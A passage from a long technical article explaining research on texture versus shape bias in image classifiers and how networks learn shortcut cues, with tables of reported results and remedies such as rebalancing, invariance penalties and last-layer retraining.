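| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that is the standard test subject in this field, chose the texture nearly four times out of five. The shape bias formula leaves out the many answers that match neither cue. In a later test of another ResNet-50, 11.7% of answers matched the shape, 48.4% matched the texture, and about 40% matched neither. This gives a shape bias of 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%.

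Experiments by Baker and colleagues fit this less dramatic account. They also filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of another object, and VGG-19's top prediction matched the shape for 5 of them, the texture for 4 and neither for the other 31. The network assigned a higher probability to the shape's label than to the texture's for 14 of 20 man-made objects, but for only 3 of 20 animals.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks ignore global shape because they can label ImageNet's pictures without it. A modified ResNet-50 whose units depend on at most 9×9 pixels had the right label among its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet's test pictures, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version. So the researchers repainted every picture in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which makes texture useless for predicting the label. When both networks were trained and tested on the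 repainted pictures, the modified one scored 10.0% on the same measure and the ordinary one 79.0%.

The ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It also coped better with nearly all the distortions tested, such as noise and contrast changes, although it did worse on blurred images. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the texture bias comes from the ImageNet data, not from the network's design.

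### What training contributes

Repainted photographs are unnatural training data. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether ordinary variations in the training pictures would have a similar effect, beginning with cropping. Standard ImageNet training uses a randomly chosen part of each picture, which may be as little as 8% of its area. A crop that small may show a patch of fur and no outline, so a network trained to label it "cat" can only learn to use the fur.

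Hermann and colleagues then changed the training of a ResNet-50 one step at a time, keeping each change when they added the next:

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + distortions applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
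| + training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Changing the architecture had much less effect. A ResNet-50 that used attention, the main operation of transformers, instead of convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the convolutional version. A network modelled on the primate visual system had a shape bias of 20.3%. When Hermann and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, the networks learned to label them by shape about as easily as by texture. The convolutional design therefore does not prevent a network from using shape, at least on tasks like these.

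The network in the last row of the table now classifies by shape more often than by texture, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs has dropped by 5.5 points, and it correctly labels only 30.5% of hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet categories, compared with 22.4% for the standard network. A network can thus have a shape bias well above 50% and still be poor at recognising things from their shape alone. One reason is that shape bias is a relative measure, which rises if the network gets better at recognising shape or merely gets worse at recognising texture.

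### Preferring a cue and depending on it

For several years, the texture bias was considered nearly settled. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* and raise three objections to the cue-conflict pictures.

The first objection is that the "textures" contain more than texture, because style transfer also carries over colours and pieces of contour. A boat repainted with chairs has bits of chair all over it. This is a good objection, and the original study partly acknowledges it. Its texture pictures for man-made objects often showed many copies of the object side by side, such as a mass of bottles. The study defines this as a texture because the pattern is statistically the same everywhere. But a network that answers "bottle" may have recognised the neck of a bottle, which is a local shape.

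The researchers also object that the texture covers the background as well as the object, so there is more of it. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence for this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. When they removed the texture from the background and left it on the object, shape bias rose consistently across 86 networks. The increase was about as large as the increase from training on repainted pictures, even though the networks were unchanged.

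The remaining objection is that the people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape. Burgert and colleagues used an alphabetical list of names instead, but they also used different pictures, so their experiment doesn't show how much the icons mattered.

A more basic problem is that a conflict test measures which cue wins when two cues disagree, not how much the network needs each cue when they agree. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each label. In a photograph of an elephant, the shape gives "elephant" 3 points, and the grey, wrinkled skin gives 4 points to both "elephant" and "rhinoceros". The network answers "elephant" by 7 points to 4. Without the texture, "elephant" still wins by 3 to 0. Without the shape, the two labels tie at 4 and the network is wrong half the time. But if we put elephant skin on a cat, the shape gives "cat" 3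 points and the skin gives "elephant" 4, so "cat" loses. This network always follows texture in a conflict, even though it needs shape to label elephants reliably.

Burgert and colleagues measured dependence by weakening one kind of feature at a time and recording how much accuracy remained. They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 photographs in 16 categories. They weakened texture by smoothing surfaces with a filter that keeps strong edges, and disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6×6 grid disrupts local shape too, because few parts of an object fit inside one piece. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

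| | Texture weakened | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional, 2023) | 93% | 95% | 65% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional, 2019) | 89% | 87% | 24% |
| MobileNetV3 (convolutional, 2019) | 76% | 80% | 22% |
| ViT (transformer) | 92% | 93% | 64% |
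| CLIP (transformer trained with captions) | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The 28% is hard to reconcile with the idea that a standard ResNet-50 mainly recognises patches of texture. After the 6×6 shuffle, an elephant's skin still appears in pieces about 37 pixels wide, yet the network fails. This suggests that a network with access to larger regions doesn't restrict itself to patches, even though the network limited to 9×9 pixels did fairly well on ImageNet with patches alone.

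The columns for texture and local shape are not a fair comparison, though. By the researchers' measures, a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used here left about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. If the filter had been as destructive as the shuffle, the 80% would presumably have been lower. Shuffling also creates new edges where the pieces meet. Modern training often includes pictures with missing or pasted-in patches, so part of the improvement from 28% to 62% may come from familiarity with such pictures, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge.

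The 3×3 test in the global shape column shows that neither people nor networks need the overall arrangement of an object's parts to label a clear photograph, but not whether they can use it. People can see global shape, yet they keep 97% of their accuracy on the 3×3 version. A ninth of a photograph may contain an elephant's whole head, which is enough to recognise the animal. When Baker and colleagues scrambled plain silhouettes, which have no eyes or skin, people did very badly.

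Burgert and colleagues present all this as refuting the idea that convolutional networks have a built-in texture bias. But Geirhos and colleagues had attributed the bias to ImageNet and had not claimed it was built in. Both groups broadly agree with Hermann and colleagues about the role of training. They disagree about whether "texture" is the right name for what standard networks use.

### The same pieces in a different order

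A good test of global shape has to change only the arrangement of the parts. Nicholas Baker and the vision scientist James Elder attempted this in 2022 with pictures they called "Frankensteins", according to York University, where Elder works. They cut silhouettes in half across the middle, flipped the lower half from left to right, and rejoined the halves, so that the objects had the right local features in the wrong places. The pictures confused people but not the convolutional networks, which suggests that the networks weren't using the arrangement. Doshi and colleagues point out that the method does nothing to a symmetrical object, and that a black silhouette can hide subtle changes.

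Doshi and colleagues replaced the silhouettes with visual anagrams. An image generator produces a painting of a wolf, for example, from 16 square pieces that form an elephant when rearranged. There are 72 such pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network's configural shape score is the percentage of pairs in which it labels both pictures correctly. If a network labels both of these pictures "wolf" because the pieces contain wolf fur, and makes the same kind of mistake in every pair, it gets half of the pictures right but scores 0. Guessing would score about 1.2% (1/9 × 1/9).

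| Network | Training | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| Networks limited to patches of 9 to 33 pixels | ImageNet labels | 1–6% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | ImageNet labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 (transformer) | pictures without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (transformer) | pictures with captions | 77.8% |

With 72 pairs, the standard error of these scores is about four to six points, so the difference between ResNet-50 and the first transformer could be chance, but the jump to 61% could not. The best of the 86 networks scored close to people. SigLIP and the transformer trained on labels both score about 75% on ImageNet, so ImageNet accuracy doesn't explain the differences. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the transformer design isn't enough either, since both transformers and convolutional networks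 do poorly if they learned from labels alone. But all the top performers are transformers, so the comparison doesn't show whether a convolutional network with the same training would do equally well.

Training on repainted pictures, which had raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, made little or no difference to the configural score. Adversarial training also raised shape bias without improving that score. These results are the clearest evidence that shape bias and sensitivity to global shape are different. Across the 86 networks, the configural score also predicted related abilities better than shape bias did. Its correlation with a tendency to rely on the object instead of the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias.

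The style of the pictures may account for part of the gap in scores. The anagrams are paintings in black on grey, and a network trained on captioned web pictures has probably seen more paintings than one trained on ImageNet. But Doshi and colleagues also compared the networks' internal activity for different pairs of pictures. In ResNet-50, two pictures made of the same pieces produced more similar activity than two pictures of the same animal, right up to the last layer. In a transformer with a high score, this was true only in the early layers, and by the end the shared pieces no longer affected how similar the activity was.

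The researchers also restricted which patches of the picture could share information in DINOv2's middle layers while it was running. The score collapsed when each patch could use information only from patches at most two steps away, but hardly changed when each could use only more distant ones. So this network relies on relations between distant parts of the picture, which recognition by global shape requires.

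### Joining up broken outlines

Another way to test global shape is to break the outline into fragments. People readily see a frying pan in a scatter of short lines because the visual system joins fragments that line up, which psychologists call contour integration. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 50 people and 1,038 networks recognised objects from such fragments. The pictures showed everyday objects in 12 categories, with 12% to 100% of the maximum number of fragments that fit along the contours without overlapping. Some people saw short lines that followed the contour, and others saw dots, which have no direction.

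The researchers got answers from the networks in two ways. In the first, they matched the ImageNet labels that a network already produced to the 12 categories. In the second, they kept the network as it was but trained a new final layer on 120 fragmented pictures at each level. The table gives approximate accuracies from the curves they fitted to the results. Guessing would give 8%.

| | 12% of fragments | 35% of fragments | 100% of fragments |
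|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 52% | 83% |
| Networks with a new final layer | 25% | 35% | 44% |
| Networks as they were | 7% | 11% | 15% |

With their original labels, most networks did poorly at identifying what the fragments showed. Training the new final layer helped a great deal, and at the sparsest level the average network did slightly better than people, who had no such training. But people improved much more as the outlines filled in, gaining about 60 points between the sparsest and the fullest pictures, while the networks gained about 20.

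The averages hide large differences between networks. Training set size accounted for about two thirds of the variance in accuracy (r = 0.81), while computation per picture (r = 0.33) and architecture mattered less. Networks began to approach human accuracy only when they had learned from around five billion pictures. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles both text and images, came close to human accuracy without any extra training. Because the networks differ in many ways at once, these correlations don't prove that more pictures alone would raise accuracy.

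People and networks did better with lines than with dots. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference the integration bias and treat it as the mark of contour integration, since only the lines show which way the contour runs. The bias was larger in people than in networks, and larger in networks trained on more data. Researchers can also train networks to have it. When Lonnqvist and colleagues added fragmented pictures to the training of a small convolutional network, its shape bias rose above that of the network trained on repainted pictures, though it became slightly worse at full-colour photographs. Doshi (2025) found that after ordinary training, standard convolutional networks don't integrate contours the way people do, but they can learn to with further training.

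The title of the 2025 paper presents contour integration as the basis of human-like vision. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract summarising the same comparison, is more cautious. It points out that networks which label colour photographs perfectly can fail on the fragments, so objects can be recognised without integrating contours. The researchers wonder whether recognising contours and recognising objects are separate processes in people. The abstract puts all the networks far below people on the fragments, which doesn't match the paper's result for GPT-4o but does match the results for nearly all the others.

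The newest large comparison found a similar gap on silhouettes. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested more than 200 networks on 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and published the results in *iScience*. According to the Südostschweiz news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), some of the pictures were plain black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture such as fur, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which keeps the details but destroys the outline. No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people on silhouettes. The networks varied widely in design and training, so the weakness isn't confined to the older convolutional ones.

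But silhouettes and outlines leave out much of what people mean by shape. Shading and the contours inside an object also show its form, especially from an unusual angle, as *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reports that networks that learn from many views of a scene now match people in some tests of three-dimensional shape.

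### Texture or local parts

For convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training, "relies on local parts" describes the evidence better than "texture-biased". Reliance on local parts explains why VGG-19 recognised scrambled silhouettes, which have virtually no texture, and why ResNet-50 does so badly when a fine shuffle breaks up the parts. It also explains much of the cue-conflict result, because the textures in those pictures contained local shapes. "Texture-biased" still correctly describes how these networks answer when shape and texture conflict, but it is misleading as an account of what they need to label an ordinary photograph.

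Modern training weakens this dependence in some convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50 and ConvNeXtV2, but less or hardly at all in others, such as EfficientNet. The improved networks don't necessarily use whole shapes, since a network can become less dependent on local parts by using more kinds of cue. The best evidence for the use of global shape comes from the anagrams, and it applies to large transformers trained with captions or on unlabelled pictures. Even for these, success on anagrams doesn't guarantee human-level accuracy on silhouettes.

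Neither description holds for every kind of picture. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on other image collections and repeated their tests. On medical images, removing colour usually hurt performance badly. On aerial and satellite images, the network relied much more on texture, and less on local shape, than it did on everyday photographs. Many aerial and satellite categories, such as fields and residential areas, have no characteristic outline. The texture of the ground is plausibly a core feature for a label like "field", and a network that relies on it would then be using the right property.

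## Why does training settle on accidental cues, and what changes that?

Whether a network relies on shape, texture or background depends partly on which it learns first. Each training step makes the change that lowers the loss fastest, so a network tends to learn a surface cue that is easy to detect and usually right before a core feature that is faint but always right. A model with only two weights is enough to show why this early advantage can last.

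### A worked example

Suppose each picture of a cow or a camel comes down to two numbers. One is a surface cue of size 3, such as the background, which agrees with the label in 95% of the pictures. The other is a core feature of size 1, such as the animal's build, which always agrees. If the label y is +1 for cows and −1 for camels, the core feature is c = y, while the cue is s = 3y in 95% of the pictures and s = −3y in the rest. Logistic regression, which amounts to a network with a single layer, gives each picture the score

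z = w_s·s + w_c·c

and answers "cow" if z is positive. The loss, −log p, is then log(1 + e^(−yz)), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Each training step raises a weight in proportion to its gradient, which (apart from the sign) is the average of (1 − p)·y·s for the cue and of (1 − p)·y·c for the core feature. With both weights at zero, p is 0.5 for every picture, so the first gradients are:

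- cue: 0.5 × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35
- core feature: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The table tracks the model during training, where each step changes each weight by a tenth of its gradient. The last column gives the score for a cow on sand, which must be positive for the answer to be right.

| Steps | Weight on cue | Weight on core feature | Gradient for core feature | Score for a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
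| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.15 | −1.5 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 1.06 | 0.07 | −1.2 |
| 230 | 0.62 | 1.84 | 0.05 | about 0 |

After ten steps, the model gets every picture with the usual background right and every exception wrong. The gradient for the core feature has already dropped by more than two thirds. Every picture contains the core feature, but the model now gets most pictures right, so 1 − p is small for those pictures and they add little to the gradient. The model takes about 230 steps to start getting the exceptions right.

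Even then, the classifier doesn't drop the cue. With more training, its weight on the core feature keeps growing slowly, while its weight on the cue levels off near 0.49. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) analyses this effect in linear classifiers. Training approaches the rule that separates the two categories by the widest margin, which may ignore the cue completely. But the cue's weight relative to the core feature's can shrink as slowly as 1/ln t, where t is the number of training steps.

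If the cue agreed with the label in every training picture, there would be no exceptions to correct the model. The two weights would stay in the ratio 3 to 1 however long training ran, and the model would misclassify every picture with a reversed background. Even when there are exceptions, a large network may keep relying on the cue because it can memorise them.

### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

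The example illustrates simplicity bias and gradient starvation. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules before complex ones, or instead of them. Once the first feature fits most of the examples, the other features get little gradient, which is called gradient starvation. Training favors the cue in the example because the cue is larger, but in a network it can also favor a cue because that cue needs a simpler rule.

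Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the categories using that feature alone. They made 50,000 training pictures, each with a handwritten digit above a small photograph, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. The trained networks did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the digits among the test pictures, but performance hardly changed when they shuffled the vehicles. On artificial data, the networks relied only on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time, even though several complex features were always right. Simplicity bias can therefore lower accuracy even on ordinary test data. Combining several networks or using adversarial training did not reliably help.

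The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines it formally. One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the fully trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens with two coupled features of unequal strength, in networks wide enough to behave almost linearly. In one experiment, two categories of points in a plane were shifted slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them. After the shift, the trained network no longer used the vertical direction, as it had before. Neither longer training, a different optimiser nor a different architecture restored its use.

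Neither tendency is always harmful. If the dominant feature is still reliable once the network is deployed, starving the weaker features of gradient can prevent overfitting, and many researchers think simplicity bias is why large networks generalise at all.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, proved a related result for a small convolutional network. In their model, one patch of each picture contains a core pattern of strength β_c and another contains a surface cue of strength β_s, which agrees with the label in a share α of the training pictures. Let x_c and x_s measure how closely a filter matches each pattern, and let η be the step size. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the growth in one step is

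- for the cue: between η·β_s³·(2α − 1)·x_s² and η·β_s³·α·x_s²
- for the core feature: between η·β_c³·α·x_c² and η·β_c³·x_c²

In the worked example (β_s = 3, β_c = 1, α = 0.95), the factor for the cue is at least 27 × 0.9 = 24.3, while the factor for the core feature is at most 1. Growth depends on the square of the current match, so an early lead widens. If a filter starts out matching both patterns equally, its match with the core pattern will have grown by only about 4% when its match with the cue rises sharply. At that point the network answers by the cue alone and gets every exception wrong. If the core feature is stronger, the network learns it quickly even from unbalanced data. The theorem covers only the early training of a two-layer network, so it explains which feature is learned first better than it explains what the network finally learns.

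### Planted cues

*Hiding a plane with a pixel* (Malhotra, Evans and Bowers, 2020) tested whether a network would classify pictures by a tiny cue instead of the object. The researchers enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs to 224×224 pixels and changed one of the 50,176 pixels in each training picture. The pixel's position and colour depended on the category, with some random variation. They then trained a 16-layer and a 101-layer network on these pictures, both already trained to label ImageNet pictures.

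Both networks classified new pictures almost perfectly when the added pixel matched the category. When the pixel belonged to another category, accuracy fell to chance or below, because the networks followed the pixel. Without the added pixel, the 16-layer network was close to chance and the deeper one did somewhat better. Enlarging a photograph smooths it, so a single odd pixel stands out more than one pixel in 50,176 would suggest, but the results were similar on the original 32×32 pictures.

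The pixel predicted the label almost perfectly, so training did not favour using the object instead. Malhotra and colleagues therefore changed the training to encourage the 16-layer network to use the object. When only three of the ten categories had the pixel, the network learned the other seven by their appearance, with nearly 90% accuracy, but still relied completely on the pixel for the three. They also trained the network on unaltered photographs of all ten categories before training it on pictures with the pixel. Afterwards its accuracy was close to chance on pictures without the pixel, so it had lost what it had learned about the objects. When 90% of the training pictures had the pixel, accuracy on pictures without it was about 70%, compared with about 90% after ordinary training.

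Malhotra and colleagues got the network to largely ignore the pixel by replacing its first layer with fixed edge filters modelled on cells in the primate visual cortex, which respond weakly to isolated pixels. But accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 dropped from about 95% to about 70%, partly because this version worked without colour. They acknowledge that a cue large enough to pass through the filters would defeat the method.

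A network can also learn a cue that appears in only a few training pictures. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) used three collections of 50,000 or 60,000 pictures each, and added a fixed pattern to a few training pictures of one category. They then added the pattern to test pictures and counted how often the predicted probability of that category rose by more than 10 percentage points. When the pattern was strong random noise, altering one to three training pictures was enough to raise this count significantly. Accuracy on unaltered test pictures hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not detect the problem.

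The head start can't explain this result, since three pictures contribute almost nothing to the first gradients. A more likely explanation is that no other training picture contains the pattern, so no other example contradicts the association. Yang and colleagues cite a natural case in which a face classifier trained on Tony Blair against a pink background became more likely to output "Tony Blair" for anyone in front of pink. They found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, weakened such associations, but in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments it increased reliance on a common pixel.

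### Chest X-rays

Medical images contain cues of this kind that nobody planted. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested pneumonia classifiers on 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. They warned that such networks can often identify the hospital an X-ray came from. This helps a network on the ordinary test if pneumonia is more common at one hospital than another. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a pneumonia network that relied on hospital-specific markers in the images instead of the state of the lungs.

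The effect is easier to measure for a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. The drain shows up clearly on X-rays, so a network can learn to detect the treatment. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) reports that a convolutional network that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Part of this gap might arise because treated collapses are larger and easier to see. Still, the network did worse on patients without a drain, who are most likely to need the diagnosis.

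The X-ray machine can affect a classifier's accuracy as much as the hospital does. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (2024), COVID-19 classifiers worked at a second hospital, with some loss of accuracy, if its machines converted exposure into brightness in the same way, but failed on machines that converted it differently. A change in brightness can also make signs of disease harder to read, so this failure alone doesn't show that the networks had learned to recognise the machine. A comparison of networks on four collections of chest X-rays, also summarised in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, found no architecture that was consistently robust to a change of collection, and attributed the failures mainly to the data.

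### Shortcuts as competing strategies

The theorems above describe how a cue gets ahead of the core feature, but not whether the core feature can catch up. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models the later stages of training as a game. Each training picture is a player with two strategies, pulling the weights towards the core feature or pulling them towards the shortcut. A player's payoff is how much an update lowers the loss on that picture. The strategy with the higher payoff gains players in the next round, and a few players switch at random.

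In the game's two stable outcomes, the pictures either all pull towards the core feature or all pull towards the shortcut. The core strategy may bring a higher reward once every picture uses it, but the shortcut brings more while most pictures still use the shortcut. If each update averages over the whole training set, training settles on the shortcut. If each update uses a small random batch, some batches happen to contain mostly pictures that pull towards the core feature. The core strategy brings a high reward in those batches and eventually takes over. In this model, the outcome therefore depends on the randomness of training as well as on the data. Noise in the pictures themselves, unlike the randomness of small batches, favours the shortcut.

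The experiments support the general picture better than the strong conclusion about batches. Li and colleagues trained a network on coloured digits whose colour predicted the label 90% of the time. It learned the colour quickly and the digits later. Accuracy on the ordinary test was 97.1% when each update used the whole training set and 98.1% with batches of 128. Colour alone would give 90%, so both networks had learned to recognise most of the digits. The theory assumes that separate groups of neurons handle the two features. Small batches aren't enough to prevent shortcuts, since image classifiers normally train on them already and still learn shortcuts.

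The amount of data can also affect which cues a network learns, according to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares learning to finding the shortest description of the training data. A simple shortcut has a short description, but each exception makes the total longer, and a larger dataset has more exceptions. Beyond some size, the more complex rule gives a shorter description overall. Networks followed this pattern on a partly artificial benchmark. But more data can also lead a network to learn complex cues that are unreliable. And if the shortcut has no exceptions in the data, adding more data of the same kind does not favor the more complex rule.

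### Changing which pictures count

The standard benchmark for testing remedies is Waterbirds, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Its images show waterbirds and landbirds against water or land, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, according to *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022). Researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

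The most direct remedy is to add counterexamples. In the worked example, if new pictures lowered the cue's agreement with the label to 50%, its first gradient would be 0.5 × 3 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. Developers can collect counterexamples, as some have done with extra training positions for Go programs, or generate them. *RoentMod* (2025), for instance, describes a system that edits real chest X-rays to help find and correct shortcuts. Both approaches require the developer to know which combinations are missing.

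Discarding pictures can have the same effect. Cutting every group in Waterbirds to the size of the smallest leaves only 224 pictures, but a network trained on these did much better on its worst group than one trained on the full set. Deng and colleagues' own method starts with such a balanced subset and gradually adds the other pictures, so that the network begins to learn the core feature first. The table gives their reported results.

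| Training on Waterbirds | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.0% | 97.1% |
| Balanced subset only | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| Balanced subset, then gradual expansion | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| More weight on the worst group | 86.7% | 93.2% |
| Automatic search for the neglected pictures | 86.7% | 93.3% |

The fourth row is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. It minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, rather than the average loss over all pictures. This requires labels for the background as well as the bird, and slow training, because the network can otherwise fit the small groups before it has seen much of the large ones. In Deng and colleagues' runs, a faster setting reduced worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 77.3%. *SAGE* (2026) lists 89.9% for the same method, so differences of a few points between methods may partly reflect how carefully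 each was tuned. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data reaches 92.9%.

The method in the last row trains a first network to find the neglected pictures, so it needs no background labels for training. But it still uses labelled groups in the validation data, the pictures set aside for choosing between settings. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) classes several other methods the same way.

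None of these methods can rebalance or reweight a group that has no pictures, as happens in Waterbirds-100, a harder version in which every training picture has the matching background. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) reports 86.3% on its worst group, compared with 56.7% for the best earlier method it tested. It uses a small set of picture pairs that show which change should leave the answer the same. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) raises the figure above 90% by first training a network to produce representations that don't depend on the background. Neither method needs bird labels for pictures from the missing groups, but the developer must first decide that the background is irrelevant.

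### Penalising rules that vary

Invariant risk minimisation, Arjovsky and colleagues' method, doesn't require anyone to label the cue, only to keep the environments separate. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes the version used in practice, which multiplies the network's score by a dummy factor w, fixed at 1, and minimises

Σ_e [R_e + λ·(∂R_e/∂w)²]

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative shows whether a larger or smaller factor would reduce the loss in that environment. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, 80% of the cows are on grass in one environment and 90% in the other. If the same proportions of camels are on sand, a rule that uses only the background should give an animal on grass a score of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first environment and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second. No single score suits both, so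 the rule incurs a penalty that a rule based on the animal's build can avoid.

On a set of coloured digits, *Invariance Pair Guidance* reports 66.9% accuracy for this method, compared with 16.1% for standard training. The results on birds are less encouraging. In *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024), researchers trained classifiers on two environments that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then tested them where it almost never did. Invariant risk minimisation and group DRO both still relied on the background, to a degree roughly between the levels the two training environments would support. The paper's own method nearly eliminated this reliance, so the two environments contained the information needed to do so.

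### Guiding explanations and using language

Another approach is to mark the object in each training picture and push the network to base its answer on the marked area. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, November 2026) compared several ways of doing this. Some methods calculate how sensitive the answer is to each pixel, which is a common way to explain a network's answer, and penalise sensitivity outside the object. Another adds training on pictures that show only the object.

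They tested these methods on pictures of clothes pasted onto photographs, with a coloured square, the background or an overall tint as the surface cue. When the cue no longer matched the label, training on the object alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. The penalties raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of the explanation that fell on the object by up to 14 points. So a network's explanation can look much better while its answers hardly change. Even these accuracy gains are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each method's strength by its score on the same test. Marking the object helps little against a tint, because the tint covers the object too.

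Language guidance does not require anyone to mark objects or name a cue. In October 2026, Gowda, Jain and colleagues tested two versions in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*. Both use a language model whose weights stay fixed. The explicit version gives the language model a description of each category and trains the vision network to produce similar representations for pictures whose categories have similar descriptions. The implicit version passes the picture's representation through a block of the language model before the final layer.

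| Waterbirds group | Standard | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 77.0% | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| Landbird on land | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.7% |
| Landbird on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |

Both versions improve every group, but the gap between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land grows slightly, from 64 to 65 or 67 points. For waterbirds, the gain therefore looks more like a general improvement than a weaker reliance on the background. For landbirds, the gap shrinks by four or five points. The standard network's worst-group score here is also far below the 70.0% that Deng and colleagues report, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

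### Who names the cue?

The methods with the largest gains on Waterbirds require someone to have identified the background as the problem. That is easy on a benchmark built around one known cue. In a hospital, a developer may not think of the drain until a network has failed on patients without one. An invariance penalty does not require anyone to name the cue, but someone still has to choose environments across which the cue varies.

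A few remedies avoid this requirement by relying on a general assumption. Malhotra and colleagues' fixed filters assume that the cue is very fine detail. *Gradient Starvation* proposes a penalty on large scores, so that examples the network has already fitted continue to influence training. In the experiment with points in a plane, the penalty led the network to use both directions again. But the penalty only encourages a network to learn more features, and does not identify which of them belong to the concept.

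*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an attempt to automate naming the cue. The researchers split a chest X-ray network's internal activity into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated collapsed lungs from other cases. They then asked a language model to rate how spurious each one was. In one version they mentioned tubes and drains, and in the other they asked only whether a feature marked something that isn't itself evidence of a collapsed lung. No person has to name the cue in the second version, but the language model must have learned that a drain is a treatment and not a sign of the disease, which the X-rays and their labels don't show.

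## Can a network contain the right concept and not use it?

A network that classifies birds by the background may also have learned to recognise the birds themselves. If so, only the weight it gives to each kind of evidence needs correcting. Most remedies for shortcuts instead train the whole network differently, on the assumption that ordinary training gives it the wrong features.

### Refitting the last layer

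The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum. If the earlier layers turn a picture x into a list of numbers h(x), the score for a label is

score = w · h(x) + b

where w holds one weight for each number and b is a constant. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replaced only w and b and left everything before them alone:

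1. They took a ResNet-50 that could already label ImageNet pictures and trained it in the ordinary way on Waterbirds.
2. They froze the network and threw away its last layer.
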